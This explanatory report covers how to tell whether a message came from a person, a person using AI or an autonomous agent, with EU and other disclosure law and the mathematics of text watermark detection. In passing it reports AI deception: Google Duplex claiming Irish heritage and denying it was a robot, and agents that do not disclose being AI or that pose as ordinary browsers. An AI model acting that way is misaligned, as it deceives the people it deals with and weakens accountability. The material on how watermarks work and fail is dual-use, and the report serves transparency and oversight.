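# Attributing online actions: was it a person, a person using AI, or an autonomous agent?

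## What it means to say who or what sent something

Attributing an online action means working out who or what caused it. For most of the internet's history, this required identifying the person who acted or who wrote the script that did. Software can now write fluent prose and operate a web browser, so a recipient often has to ask first whether a person took the action.

Suppose a city council receives an email from a resident whose bins have not been collected for three weeks. The message cites the council's legal duty to collect household waste, lists the missed dates and asks for a written reply within ten working days. The name and address belong to a real household.

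The same email could have been produced in several ways. The resident may have written it without generative AI, as an *unaided person*. Or the resident may have asked a chatbot to turn an angry paragraph into a formal letter, read the result and sent it. The sender is then an *AI-assisted person*, someone who used an AI tool to draft, edit or carry out part of an action but decided on that action. Or the resident may have told an AI program weeks ago to handle household problems, and the program detected the missed collections, found the complaints address, wrote the email and sent it. The sender is then an *autonomous agent*, software that chose and carried out the particular action itself, though a person may have set its general goal. The resident is the agent's *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts. Its *operator* is whoever runs it and holds its keys and logs, which may be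 the resident or a company. A *bot* is a simpler program, a fixed script with no language model choosing its actions, such as one that sends the same complaint every Monday.

*AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales. EconoTimes, citing a report in The Guardian, says about half the emails to one British MP's office now involve some form of AI (*AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload*, 2026).

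Most of it looks like people writing with AI help rather than agents at work. Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan collected 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers attributed a surge in requests to the public's use of AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. Their paper, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026), identifies easily produced, legally sophisticated text as the driver in 87% of the cases. The collection includes only surges that someone had publicly blamed on AI, and some began before ChatGPT existed, so the figure describes reported cases and not all requests to public bodies. Still, a resident using a chatbot is a better first guess for the bin complaint than an agent acting alone.

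### Four questions in one

"Who sent this?" runs together four questions that can have four different answers.

1. What produced the words?
2. What operated the device or connection?
3. Who holds the account or key?
4. Who decided on the action?

When a resident types a complaint and presses send, the resident is both its writer and its sender. Secretaries and ghostwriters have always separated these roles a little, and AI tools do so routinely.

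When a person pastes in a chatbot's draft, the only answer that changes is who wrote the words. When an agent works inside its owner's logged-in browser, software also does the clicking, though the account is still the owner's. The council may see no sign of this. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

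A post labeled as an AI agent's can also be a person's own words. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, was meant for AI agents only. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how security researchers at the firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and how the news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post directly as any agent.

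| Case | Words | Device or connection | Account or key | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident types the complaint | Resident | Resident | Resident | Resident |
| Resident pastes in a chatbot's draft | Language model | Resident | Resident | Resident |
| Agent in the resident's browser, told to send this complaint | Language model | Agent | Resident | Resident |
| Agent in the resident's browser, told only to look after the house | Language model | Agent | Resident | Agent |
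| Person writes a post through an "agent" account | Person | Person | Agent's registered owner | Person |

The two browser cases differ only in the last column. One is an AI-assisted person and the other is an autonomous agent, but everything that reaches the council could be identical in both cases.

### From unaided person to autonomous agent

In practice, people share the decision with software in varying amounts, though the table makes it look as if the decision belongs entirely to either the resident or the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, provides the most widely used description of those amounts. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each of five levels after the user's remaining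 role.

Their running example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The bin complaint works just as well:

| Level | User's role | What happens to the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The resident plans and writes it; the agent suggests wording on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Resident and agent divide the work, and the resident can take over at any point |
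| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the resident for facts and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything and stops only when stuck or when it needs a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent sends it; the resident can read the log or switch the agent off |

At level 1, "operator" means the user who directs the work, not the party that runs the agent and keeps its logs. An unaided person falls below the bottom of the scale because there is no agent to rate.

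The difficult cases are around level 4. Suppose the agent shows the resident a finished complaint and the resident taps "send". The resident approved this specific complaint, so it is fair to count the decision as the resident's. But *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also warns of "rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. If the complaint is the fortieth prompt the resident has approved that day, the resident has decided to send it only in a limited sense. The answer can also differ between parts of one message. If the resident asked for a complaint and the agent added a threat to sue, only the complaint was the resident's idea.

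The same product can operate at different levels of autonomy, so its name is not enough to determine the level. Staufer and colleagues placed ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research" at levels 3 to 5, sometimes within a single product. The quality of the work is not enough either. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very able agent may have to consult its user before each step. A polished legal argument about waste collection is therefore not evidence that software acted alone.

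Even a correct autonomy level doesn't show who decided on an action. Staufer and colleagues put browser agents at levels 4 and 5 because, with some of them, the user can't easily step in once the task has begun. But if a resident typed "send this complaint to the council" a minute earlier, the decision was the resident's, even though the software ran unsupervised. Attribution therefore depends on how exact the instruction was as well as on supervision. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples ranging from "be helpful" to dictating a text and the place and hour to post it. The difference between acting unsupervised and deciding what to do also helps explain an apparent conflict in the literature. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of rival definitions and scales, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while the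 Index gives several products the top rating. An agent can get that rating by finishing a task without interruption, even if it doesn't set its own aims.

A technical standard cuts the same territory differently. IEEE 3152, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines marks by which a sender can declare what is communicating. Watson (2025), in *IEEE 3152*, who chaired the working group, lists five categories:

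- a real human being, unfiltered or unaltered
- an autonomous AI system
- a hybrid operating under human oversight
- a human whose actions are steered by AI
- media that AI has significantly altered

The Knight Institute's scale does not include a human steered by AI. For example, a chatbot might propose a complaint to a resident who had no thought of making one, supply the grounds and say where to send it. The resident then types the email by hand. Checking the words, the device or the account would suggest an unaided person, even though much of the decision came from software. The category for altered media concerns a message's content rather than its sender, so a message in that category could come from a person or an autonomous agent.

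The standard is only a labelling scheme and does not cover methods for determining whether an interaction is with a machine (IEEE, 2025). A mark on the complaint would record what the sender declared, and the absence of a mark would be weak evidence about who or what sent it.

### Why addresses and accounts do not show who decided

Without a declaration, a recipient relies on the identifiers that come with any online action, which show less than people tend to assume. An IP address is where the network delivers data, and a whole household or office may share one. An account login shows that someone or something presented the right password or key. A device identifier, such as a browser cookie, shows that the same browser has returned. Together they can link the bin complaint to one laptop in one house and one resident's email account. But all three would be the same whether the resident typed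 the complaint or an agent running on that laptop sent it.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has written the most about this gap. Its account of a closed-door workshop, *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), reports that participants warned of a growing "traceability crisis" because login and logging practices assume that an identifiable human carries out each action, and agents break that assumption. The white paper that followed, *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), calls digital identity "account-centric". An agent may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions over days, sometimes for several principals and sometimes through other agents. An investigator therefore needs to know not only who logged in but also which agent acted, with what authority, through which tools, and who had delegated the task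 to whom.

These are practitioners' judgements, not measurements, and "crisis" may overstate the problem for a council that mainly needs to know whether bin collections were missed. But the practitioners seem right that a login record can be accurate and still not contain the instruction that led to the action.

Zerhoudi and colleagues use that point to argue that an outside observer cannot classify any single post with certainty as "autonomous" or "directed". An agent might write a post entirely on its own, but it could have produced the same post if an operator had privately told it to write about that topic, in that community's style, at about that time. The observer can see the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies, but not whether there was an instruction, so both histories fit the evidence.

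The paper offers this as a conjecture and allows that evidence can make one possible history more likely than another. If an agent responds to an unforeseeable event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, autonomy becomes more likely, although the agent might still be following a standing order to comment on all breaking news. A slow response proves nothing. The argument also assumes that the observer can't see how the operator configured the agent. Someone who can read the instructions can judge much better whether the agent acted on its own.

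Li is more optimistic about timing. Many Moltbook agents ran on software that woke them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so Li reasoned that regular posting points to an agent on its own cycle and irregular posting to a person prompting it. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5), 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1.0) and the remaining 29.9% as ambiguous. A 44-hour shutdown made it possible to test this, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall.

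That is decent evidence that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but weaker evidence about who decided on any given post. Irregular timing is also compatible with heavy automation. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active Moltbook agents and classed 99 as irregular, yet their typical gaps between actions were under four minutes. One account produced 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to type. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, since Li excluded comments and *Form Without Function* included them. Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how operators write files that fix an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules in advance, so an agent can post on a regular schedule while closely following a person's instructions.

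### What a positive result is worth

No check on a message answers all four questions, and most give only a probable answer to one. The reliability of a positive result depends on three numbers. For a check that looks for AI-written text, the *detection rate* is the share of AI-written messages that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of messages not written by AI that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all incoming messages that AI wrote.

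Suppose a council receives 10,000 messages and AI wrote 2% of them. A check detects 95% of the AI-written messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- AI wrote 200 messages, and the check flags 190 of them.
- People wrote 9,800 messages, and the check wrongly flags 98 of them.
- Of the 288 flags, 190 are right, or about 66%.

So about one in three flagged messages was written by the person who sent it, even though the check wrongly flags only one in a hundred human-written messages. Both figures could be described as "how often the check is wrong", but the first is a share of the flags and the second is a share of the human-written messages, which are far more numerous. If the false positive rate drops to 0.1%, the check wrongly flags about 10 messages instead of 98, and about 95% of flags are right.

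In general:

share of flags that are right = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the check. With detection held at 95%, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Flags that are right, at a 1% false positive rate | Flags that are right, at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% |
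| 2% | 66% | 95% |
| 18% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |

The shares in the two lower rows are realistic. Half is roughly the share reported for the MP's office, and *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites estimates that by late 2024 AI assistance was detectable in up to 18% of consumer complaints about financial products.

Negative results, unlike positive ones, become less reliable as AI text becomes more common. At a base rate of 2%, the check with a 1% false positive rate leaves 9,712 messages unflagged, of which AI wrote 10, or about one in a thousand. At a base rate of 50%, it leaves 5,200 unflagged, of which AI wrote 250, or nearly one in twenty. A second, independent piece of evidence can shift the odds further in either case.

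Researchers usually estimate base rates from whole collections of text. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who file civil cases in US federal courts without a lawyer, scored complaints for features typical of AI prose and set its threshold using complaints filed before generative AI was public. Some of those older complaints also scored high, so the study subtracted that background. After generative AI became public, the net increase was 13.9% among complaints not written on a standard form and 4.3% among those that were. The study treats its measure as a proxy for AI-consistent drafting and does not try to prove that any particular litigant used AI.

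Each of these numbers also applies to only one question. If a council knows that half its emails contain AI-written text, it still knows almost nothing about how many of those emails an agent decided to send, so it can't use 50% as the base rate when interpreting a check for agents.

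## What senders and AI companies are legally required to disclose

A missing AI label suggests a human sender only if someone had a duty to label the message and people with that duty usually comply. The broadest set of such duties is in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 and divides them between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers or runs it under its own name. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses the system, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. A resident who uses a chatbot to write a complaint to the council about bin collection is neither, and does not have to tell the council about the chatbot.

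| Duty | Who owes it | What the recipient should find |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI interaction, Article 50(1) | Provider | A clear notice, by the first contact at the latest |
| Machine-readable marking, Article 50(2) | Provider | A hidden mark in text, images, audio or video, and a tool to detect it |
| Deepfake label, Article 50(4) | Deployer | A visible or audible label |
| Public-interest text label, Article 50(4) | Deployer | A visible label, unless an editorial exception applies |

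Article 50(3), on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, has no bearing on who sent a message.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

The notice duty covers AI systems that exchange messages or actions directly with people. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give an AI label at the top of an agent's email as an example of notice. It is not enough to include a line in the terms and conditions, call the software an "assistant" or add a watermark that the reader can't see. Providers can omit the notice if the use of AI is so obvious that an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt about it. They can also omit it for systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, so police may lawfully use an undercover AI agent that passes as a person.

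Agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Providers often can't predict whether an agent will deal with a person or another machine. In that case, they must build and instruct it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. If the bin complaint came from a compliant agent, the council would learn that software sent it and on which resident's behalf, but not whether the resident had asked for this complaint or had only told the agent to look after the house.

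The duty doesn't apply when a person properly reviews an AI draft and sends it. A customer service employee who does this can therefore answer every email with AI-written text and never mention it. The lack of a notice is some evidence that the sender wasn't an agent complying with the duty, but it doesn't help distinguish a person using AI from one writing unaided.

Before the duty applied, most of the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had no documented practice of default disclosure, so many providers probably had to change their products to comply.

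### Marks that software can read

Providers must also mark generated content so that software can recognise it, and must give the people who see it a way to detect that it was generated. The mark can be a watermark within the content or signed metadata attached to the file.

The duty to mark AI output covers some rewriting as well as new text. The Irish law firm William Fry, in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), reads the guidelines as exempting grammar correction and translation but covering paraphrases that change meaning, style or structure. So a chatbot's provider must mark the result if the chatbot turns a resident's angry complaint into a formal letter, but not if it only corrects the spelling. Providers don't need to mark an agent's clicks and web requests, source code, or messages that only machines will read.

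The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 that sets out how to do the marking. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. As of its last update on 18 November, the list of signatories had 266 names (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but Article 50 still applies to any AI systems they offer in the EU.

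For images, audio and video, the Code generally requires both signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The watermark is optional for text under 200 tokens (words or word fragments), or roughly 150 English words, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Many complaint emails and nearly all text messages and product reviews are shorter than that.

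Signatories must also retain recognisable metadata marks on files users put into their systems, where technically feasible. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, signatories' terms must forbid users from intentionally removing this metadata. That gives a company grounds to act against a user who does so, but it doesn't help a recipient whose copy has already lost its mark.

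The detection tool can be a public specification, a piece of software or an online service. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, notes that it must not retain the content people submit. The tool must normally be free, but providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use if it is expensive to run. Freshfields reports that regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations get free access without volume limits. Banks are not on that list, so a newspaper editor has better access than a bank's fraud team.

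Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared tool or a readable "signpost" in the content that identifies the right detector. Until then, a recipient may have to try each company's detector, and a negative result from one is little evidence that the text didn't come from another company's model.

### Labels on deepfakes and public-interest text

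A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real or plausible people, places or events and could pass as authentic. Deployers must label deepfakes so that people can recognise them without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. Works that are clearly artistic or satirical can carry a less intrusive label.

People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt from labelling, and the European Commission applies this exemption even to deepfakes they spread on social media. The company that provides the AI tool must still mark the file. The lack of a visible label on a viral clip from a private account is therefore almost no evidence that the clip was made without AI, though a detector might still find the company's mark.

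The duty to label text is much narrower, covering only text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or public services. It does not cover private correspondence, which includes every email to the council.

Publishers can also omit the label if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must examine the substance and check facts, so a spelling check doesn't count. If an editor approves an article and an AI tool then substantively rewrites part of it, the exception no longer applies. The name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find.

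An unlabelled newspaper article can therefore be entirely AI-written and still lawful. The Code requires signatories to name the person responsible and document their review process, but not to record each review. An outsider who doubts that anyone checked a particular article may find no record of a review.

A label may not show how much a person contributed. The first draft of the Code required deployers to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content, but the final version dropped this requirement. It offers separate icons for generated and modified content, but deployers don't have to use them.

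### Dates and fines

The start dates matter when interpreting older messages. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to meet the marking and detection duty, so a chatbot launched in 2025 could lawfully produce unmarked text in October 2026. The notice and labelling duties had no such delay. Providers don't need to mark content generated before 2 August, but deployers must label older public-interest text if they publish it after that date and no exception applies.

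Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies). National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them.

### California and China

California's bot law took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote (Stanford HAI, *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents*, 2021). The law defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. An agent that sends a few emails from its owner's everyday account is unlikely to meet that definition.

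The California AI Transparency Act is closer to the EU's marking duty. Under amendments from October 2025, it applies from 2 August 2026 to providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, and offer users a visible one. They must also supply a free detection tool. The act doesn't require marks in text. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users the origin data they find in files.

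China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to platforms and users as well as AI services. AI services must add visible labels to many kinds of generated content, including text, and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell readers when a post is or may be AI-generated. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and unlike the EU's rules, the measures don't exempt personal use. A service can provide content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep a log for at least six months. An investigator might learn from that log that an unlabelled post was AI-generated.

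This section describes the California and Chinese provisions as they stood at the end of 2025, so anyone relying on them should check for later amendments.

### Making AI identify itself when asked

Some researchers have proposed a simpler rule, under which any AI would have to identify itself on request. Toby Walsh suggested a very similar rule, "Turing's Red Flag", in 2016. The Stanford HAI proposal would require every autonomous agent to produce, on demand, a cryptographic token that identifies it as artificial and names the product. For agents that learn, the token would also include a fingerprint of their ownership and training history.

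The case for the rule is that people are bad at recognising AI but adjust well once they know they are dealing with it. The essay's main example is Google Duplex, a telephone assistant that, in 2019 tests by The New York Times, claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot. A token would also let people trace an agent to whoever is accountable for it.

The essay itself raises several difficulties. A crisis counselling system might work only if callers believe it is human. It is unclear whether the rule covers an employee who supervises chatbots that turn brief notes into polished replies. People might also forge tokens and pretend to be bots to escape blame.

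The law already requires AI disclosure on request in some cases. The Commission's guidelines require providers to ensure that interactive systems disclose what they are when someone asks, as well as in the initial notice. Utah's AI law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses using generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when a customer clearly asks.

Asking whether a sender is software takes little effort, and a "yes" is fairly good evidence because few people gain by posing as software. A "no" is much weaker evidence because it could come from a person, from software that breaks the disclosure rule, or from a resident who answers truthfully about the reply although an agent wrote the original email.

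### A company chatbot, a private agent and a fraudster

If an energy company in Ireland has a chatbot built for its website and runs it under its own name, the company is the provider and must give customers a notice that they are talking to an AI. If it uses a vendor's product unchanged under the vendor's name, the vendor is the provider and must give the notice. For complaints handling, the European Commission also expects reminders during the conversation. Many replies will be too short to need a watermark, so the notice is a more reliable sign of a chatbot. If there is no notice, either a person reviewed and sent the replies or someone has probably broken the law, and a regulator can tell which company to ask.

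Suppose a private person's agent emails a stranger at an Irish council. The person has no duty to disclose anything, but the agent's provider must design it to disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents. If the provider follows the Code and the email is long enough, the provider must also watermark the text. The person has no duty to keep the disclosure in the email, and the guidelines don't specify how far a provider must go to resist an instruction to leave it out.

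It is also unclear who must give the notice if the resident assembled the agent from free components. The makers of components that are not complete AI systems have no obligations under Article 50. The resident might count as a provider, since the personal-use exemption covers only deployers, but regulators seem unlikely to pursue a hobbyist over a bin complaint. California's bot law wouldn't require a notice either, because the resident isn't using the email to sell anything or seek a vote.

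A fraudster who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, has more duties than the resident. The Commission treats activity that regularly brings financial gain as professional, so the fraudster must label a cloned voice as a deepfake. Someone who builds the system and runs it under their own name may also have to supply the notice and marks required of providers. These duties are unlikely to influence someone already committing fraud, and authorities would have to find the fraudster before imposing a fine.

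The developer of a model may have no legal duty to mark the model's output, because Article 50 applies to AI systems and doesn't explicitly cover the models inside them. The Commission only encourages developers who release a model on its own to build in marks. The Code's first draft suggested encoding marks in the weights of open models during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, but Freshfields reports that the final version softened its requirements for models. So if a bank receives a scam email without a mark, the missing mark is no reason to think a person wrote it.

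## Checking text for a watermark

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers can't see it, but software with the right secret key can measure it. Several large AI companies now add one to at least some of their text because of the EU's marking duty. If the council could run this check on the bin complaint, it might learn whether one company's model had produced much of the wording.

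### How a key replaces the random draw

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are likely and "sugary" is not. Suppose those two likely words have a 50% chance each. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.5 and "grey" otherwise.

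A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of each word is. Gruber (2026) explains in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* that at a temperature of 0 the model always takes its top-ranked word, which tends to make the prose predictable and liable to get stuck. Chatbots therefore normally run with some randomness. A watermark depends on this randomness because it replaces the random draw, and there is no draw to replace at a temperature of 0.

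The watermark changes where the random numbers come from. A mathematical function combines the secret key with the last few words and returns numbers that look random. Anyone with the key can run the same function on the finished text and recover the same numbers. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi can check the moves against the digits afterwards.

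The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme of this kind in 2022, while working at OpenAI. For each candidate token, the function returns a number *r* between 0 and 1. The software then calculates r^(1/p), where *p* is the probability the model gives that token, and writes the token with the largest result.

If *r* is 0.6 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey", and the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, the results are 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.8² = 0.64, so the software writes "grey". If the model instead gave "overcast" a probability of 0.9 and "grey" 0.1, the results would be about 0.57 and 0.11, and the software would write "overcast" despite its lower *r*.

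The exponent 1/*p* gives each token exactly the chance of winning that the model assigned it. Picking the largest *r*^(1/*p*) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(*r*)/*p*, which behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random at an average rate of *p*. When several such alarms run together, each one's chance of going off first is its rate divided by the total. Here the rates are the token probabilities, which add up to 1, so a token with a probability of 0.9 wins 90% of the time. Over many different contexts, "overcast" and "grey" appear as often as they would have without a watermark. But the winning tokens tend to have high values of *r*, which a detector can look for.

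### Scoring a passage

To check a text, the detector recalculates *r* for each word in it and adds up the values of ln(1/(1 − *r*)). A word with an *r* of 0.2 adds 0.22 to the total, while one with an *r* of 0.8 adds 1.61.

A person writing without the key cannot favour high values of *r*, so in unmarked text *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each unmarked word scores 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A marked choice between two equally likely words scores 1.5 on average, because the winner is the word with the higher of two random numbers. With four equally likely words, the average rises to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼, or about 2.08. If the model gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%, the average is only about 1.26. If only one word is possible, the average is 1, as in unmarked text.

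For simplicity, this example counts each word as one token. A free choice here is a choice between two equally likely words. One hundred marked free choices total about 150, while 100 unmarked words total about 100 with a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 100), so the marked total is 5 standard deviations higher. With only 25 free choices, the marked total is 37.5 and the unmarked total is 25 with a standard deviation of 5, so the difference is only 2.5 standard deviations.

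Factual writing is harder to mark because it leaves fewer choices of words. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work, *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can follow "Principia". If a 200-word factual passage contains only 20 free choices, its total is about 210, compared with 200 for unmarked text. The 180 forced words add noise but no signal, so the standard deviation is about 14 and the excess is only 0.7 standard deviations.

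| Marked passage | Average excess, in standard deviations | Unmarked passages that score as high | Marked passages caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, all free choices | 5 | About 6 in a million | 99% |
| 25 words, all free choices | 2.5 | About 1 in 80 | 44% |
| 200 words, 20 of them free choices | 0.7 | Nearly 1 in 4 | 5% |

Real passages mix these cases. In the bin complaint, a model has little choice of wording for the dates, address and legal references, but it could describe the smell and the inconvenience in many ways.

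Quadrupling the number of free choices only doubles the excess, so a weak watermark needs much more text. The excess would also rise, from 0.7 to 2.2, if the detector could identify the 20 free choices among the 200 words and ignore the rest. The French developer Mistral has built a detector, TextOrca, that weights words by their probability. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that the detector catches 91–95% of watermarked text at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

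Repetition can distort the score because the function returns the same *r* whenever the same few words come before the same next word. If a complaint quotes one sentence of council policy five times, a detector that scores every repetition would count the same evidence five times. A well-designed detector therefore scores each repeated phrase only once.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Aaronson's scheme has a side effect. Once the key and the preceding words are fixed, so is the next word, and a user who asks the same question twice may get the same answer twice. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the method that Anthropic has adapted for Claude, leaves some of the choice to chance. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each token through a knockout tournament:

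1. The software draws a set of candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times.
2. The key and the preceding words give each token a 0 or a 1 for each round.
3. Candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher number goes through, and chance settles a tie.
4. The winners meet in the next round, with new numbers, until one token is left. The model writes that token.

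Three rounds need eight candidates. The simplest case is a single round with two candidates, each equally likely to be "overcast" or "grey". If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey". That happens a quarter of the time, so "overcast" wins 75% of the time. After different preceding words, the numbers might be reversed, and "grey" would win 75% of the time. Across all contexts, each word still appears half the time.

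The detector looks up the numbers for the words in the text and averages them. In unmarked text, half of the numbers are 1s. In the single-round example, 62.5% of the winning words have a 1. Each extra round gives the detector another set of numbers to average, but leaves less of the word choice to chance. The paper's experiments mostly used 30 rounds. Actually running that many would require more than a billion candidates, so the software calculates the tournament's effect directly from the probabilities.

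OpenAI and Mistral deal with the loss of variety in other ways. Mistral's Keyrings uses several hidden sets of keys, while OpenAI's textGrain explicitly limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark can use up. Fan (2026) interviewed Xiang Li of the University of Pennsylvania, the first author of OpenAI's textGrain paper, for the China Science Daily article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In Li's simplified example, half the keys give "warm" a 70% chance and the other half give it 30%.

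Some critics argue that any such scheme must make the writing worse, but this objection has more force against an older type of watermark than against Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, says that a model will sometimes choose a less precise word because the watermark favours it. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) describes the older type, which divides the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list" and makes the green words more likely. Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text use a key to make a choice that a random number would otherwise make. This may sometimes produce the less apt of two words, as an ordinary random draw may.

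The test results support the defenders. Dathathri and colleagues compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, some watermarked and some not, and found no statistically significant difference. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side found no difference in quality either. Thumb ratings are crude and would probably miss an occasional poor word, but they should reveal any general decline. Fan reports that OpenAI's Astra model showed no meaningful loss of performance on several benchmarks with the textGrain watermark on.

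### Which text carries a mark

Anthropic has the widest documented watermark coverage. In August 2026 it said that future Claude models would carry a watermark, and it has since added the mark to older ones. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The marking applies worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to one region, and it includes supported models accessed through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings.

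OpenAI has been more selective. On 5 October 2026 it announced that, over the following weeks, it would start watermarking eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex for users in the EU. Text from those products remains unmarked by default elsewhere. Businesses that use OpenAI's models in their own software through its API can turn the watermark on for some models in any country, but it is off by default, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. A complaint that a Newport resident drafted in ChatGPT would therefore normally have no watermark, while the same complaint drafted in Claude probably would.

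OpenAI had a working watermark years earlier. In 2024 the technology news site The Decoder reported insiders' claims that the company's detector was 99.9% effective given enough text. OpenAI held the watermark back, and an internal survey had found that it would put off about a third of ChatGPT users. The 99.9% figure is hard to compare with the company's newer ones because almost any watermark becomes detectable with enough text.

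Google uses the SynthID watermark in Gemini, according to a September 2026 piece by the think tank CEPA. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, says Google applies it to most of the text, images, audio and video its AI generates. The company behind the Grok models also marks text from its API, but customers' administrators can opt out, according to SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking*.

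Text from an open-weight model carries a watermark only if whoever runs the model adds one, which has become easier. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) describes a new feature in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, that watermarks text with a method related to Aaronson's scheme. A company running its own customer service model can now watermark its replies without inventing a method, but a fraudster using vLLM can leave the feature off.

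### Who can run the check

Each company's detector works only with that company's key, and none of these keys is public. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open to groups that get free access under the EU's Code of Practice, to educational organisations, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. The free public tool in Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads only files, so it can't check a pasted email.

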